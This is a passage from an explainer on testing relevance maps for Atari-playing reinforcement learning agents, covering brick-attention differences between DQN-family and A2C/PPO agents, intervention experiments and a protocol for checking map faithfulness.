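In Breakout, agents trained with each of the four algorithms first shifted their attention from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before their performance had noticeably improved. By the end of training, DQN and QR-DQN agents had about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. QR-DQN agents reached final scores similar to those of A2C and PPO agents, around 400 points, so we could not have detected this difference in attention from the scores alone.

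Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they changed the colours of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels. None of the agents was noticeably affected.

Four algorithms are a small sample, and they differ in many ways. A further experiment varied the size of the replay memory, which only DQN and QR-DQN use. Attention to the bricks reached about 60% with memories of 100,000 or 1 million stored situations, but was closer to 25% with much smaller ones. DQN agents with smaller memories also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents, but the result supports a link between the profile and the agent's weakness.

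Beylier and colleagues also tested agents on a version of Pong with two balls. They gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

The profiles also reflect factors other than learning, such as an object's size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share of the relevance was much larger even before training began. They avoided this problem in Breakout by comparing agents on the same 50 inputs, so the objects looked the same to every agent.

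### Did conservation matter?

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with three methods that do not conserve the output: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a method that blurs parts of the screen. All three again showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks. The amount of relevance given to the bricks varied by method, and for A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave them more weight than the other methods did.

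This replication implies that the main finding did not depend on conservation. For the alternative methods, Beylier and colleagues took absolute values and normalised the maps, which removes the signs and the units. The difference between the algorithms remained, because it depends only on the proportions of relevance.

The three alternative methods also measured how pixels affect the last hidden layer and left out the output layer. Their agreement with LRP shows that the hidden layers of DQN and QR-DQN respond strongly to bricks, but not that LRP divides a particular Q-value correctly or that its maps can distinguish between actions. Changing the brick colour gave stronger evidence than this agreement, because that test measured the agents' play directly.

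LRP did have a practical advantage in the custom Pong games. It put more of its relevance on the labelled objects than the other methods did, each of which put over 60% on the background. But conservation does not explain this advantage, since giving every pixel an equal share would also conserve the total and put most of it on the background.

A third study, of simulated arms that press buttons, used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which can create relevance. The relevance maps still showed more attention to the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

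Conservation would matter for a stronger claim, for example that the bricks account for 6 points of a 10-point forecast. Beylier and colleagues do not make or test such claims.

### Do the maps help people?

People can find a map helpful or convincing even if it isn't faithful. In their 2021 user study, Huber, Weitz and co-workers showed people LRP maps made with the argmax rule and examined their understanding of the agents, trust and satisfaction. In a later benchmark of other saliency methods, Huber and colleagues cite this study as a sign that just showing maps to end users may not be a suitable final explanation. They also warn that a user study alone might measure only how convincing a map looks. A faithful map can also be too hard for people to read.

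### How to test a relevance map

The first step is to measure the conservation gap, as described earlier for plain Q-networks. If the gap is small, the relevance values are at least in units of the Q-value. If it is large, they can't be read in those units, but the map may still rank the objects correctly.

The next check is whether the map depends on the output. One can make a second map for the next-best action, and a third after replacing the output layer's weights with random ones. If these are scaled copies of the first map, the first map cannot explain the choice of action. Methods that do not use LRP need this check too. Huber and colleagues found that the maps from one popular blurring method depended little on the output layer, because the method measured changes in all the actions' values together. Measuring changes in only the chosen action's value largely solved the problem.

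The main test is to intervene on the input. The researcher should first write down what the map implies, for example that recolouring the bricks will lower the score and recolouring the wall will not. Changing the game state is better than painting over pixels, if the simulator allows it. Otherwise, the researcher should cover objects in at least two ways, since a black patch may look like ordinary background. The researcher should record the Q-value, the difference between the best two actions and the final score, because an object can affect one without affecting the others.

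Removing two objects separately and together tests the amounts of relevance a map assigns to them. If a map gives the ball 4 points and the bricks 3, removing both should lower the Q-value by about 7. If the joint effect is far from the sum of the separate effects, no map with one value per object can match all three effects.

The last step is to compare the map with trivial maps and maps from other methods. In the benchmark by Huber and colleagues, when noise covered the screen in Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored slightly higher on the advantage than all the methods at their standard settings. Without the random maps, readers might have taken the small differences between the methods seriously. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, so a test report should also state how the researcher covered the objects.

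When methods disagree, we should judge them by the results of the intervention. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did, but recolouring the bricks hardly affected those agents, which counts against the SmoothGrad maps.
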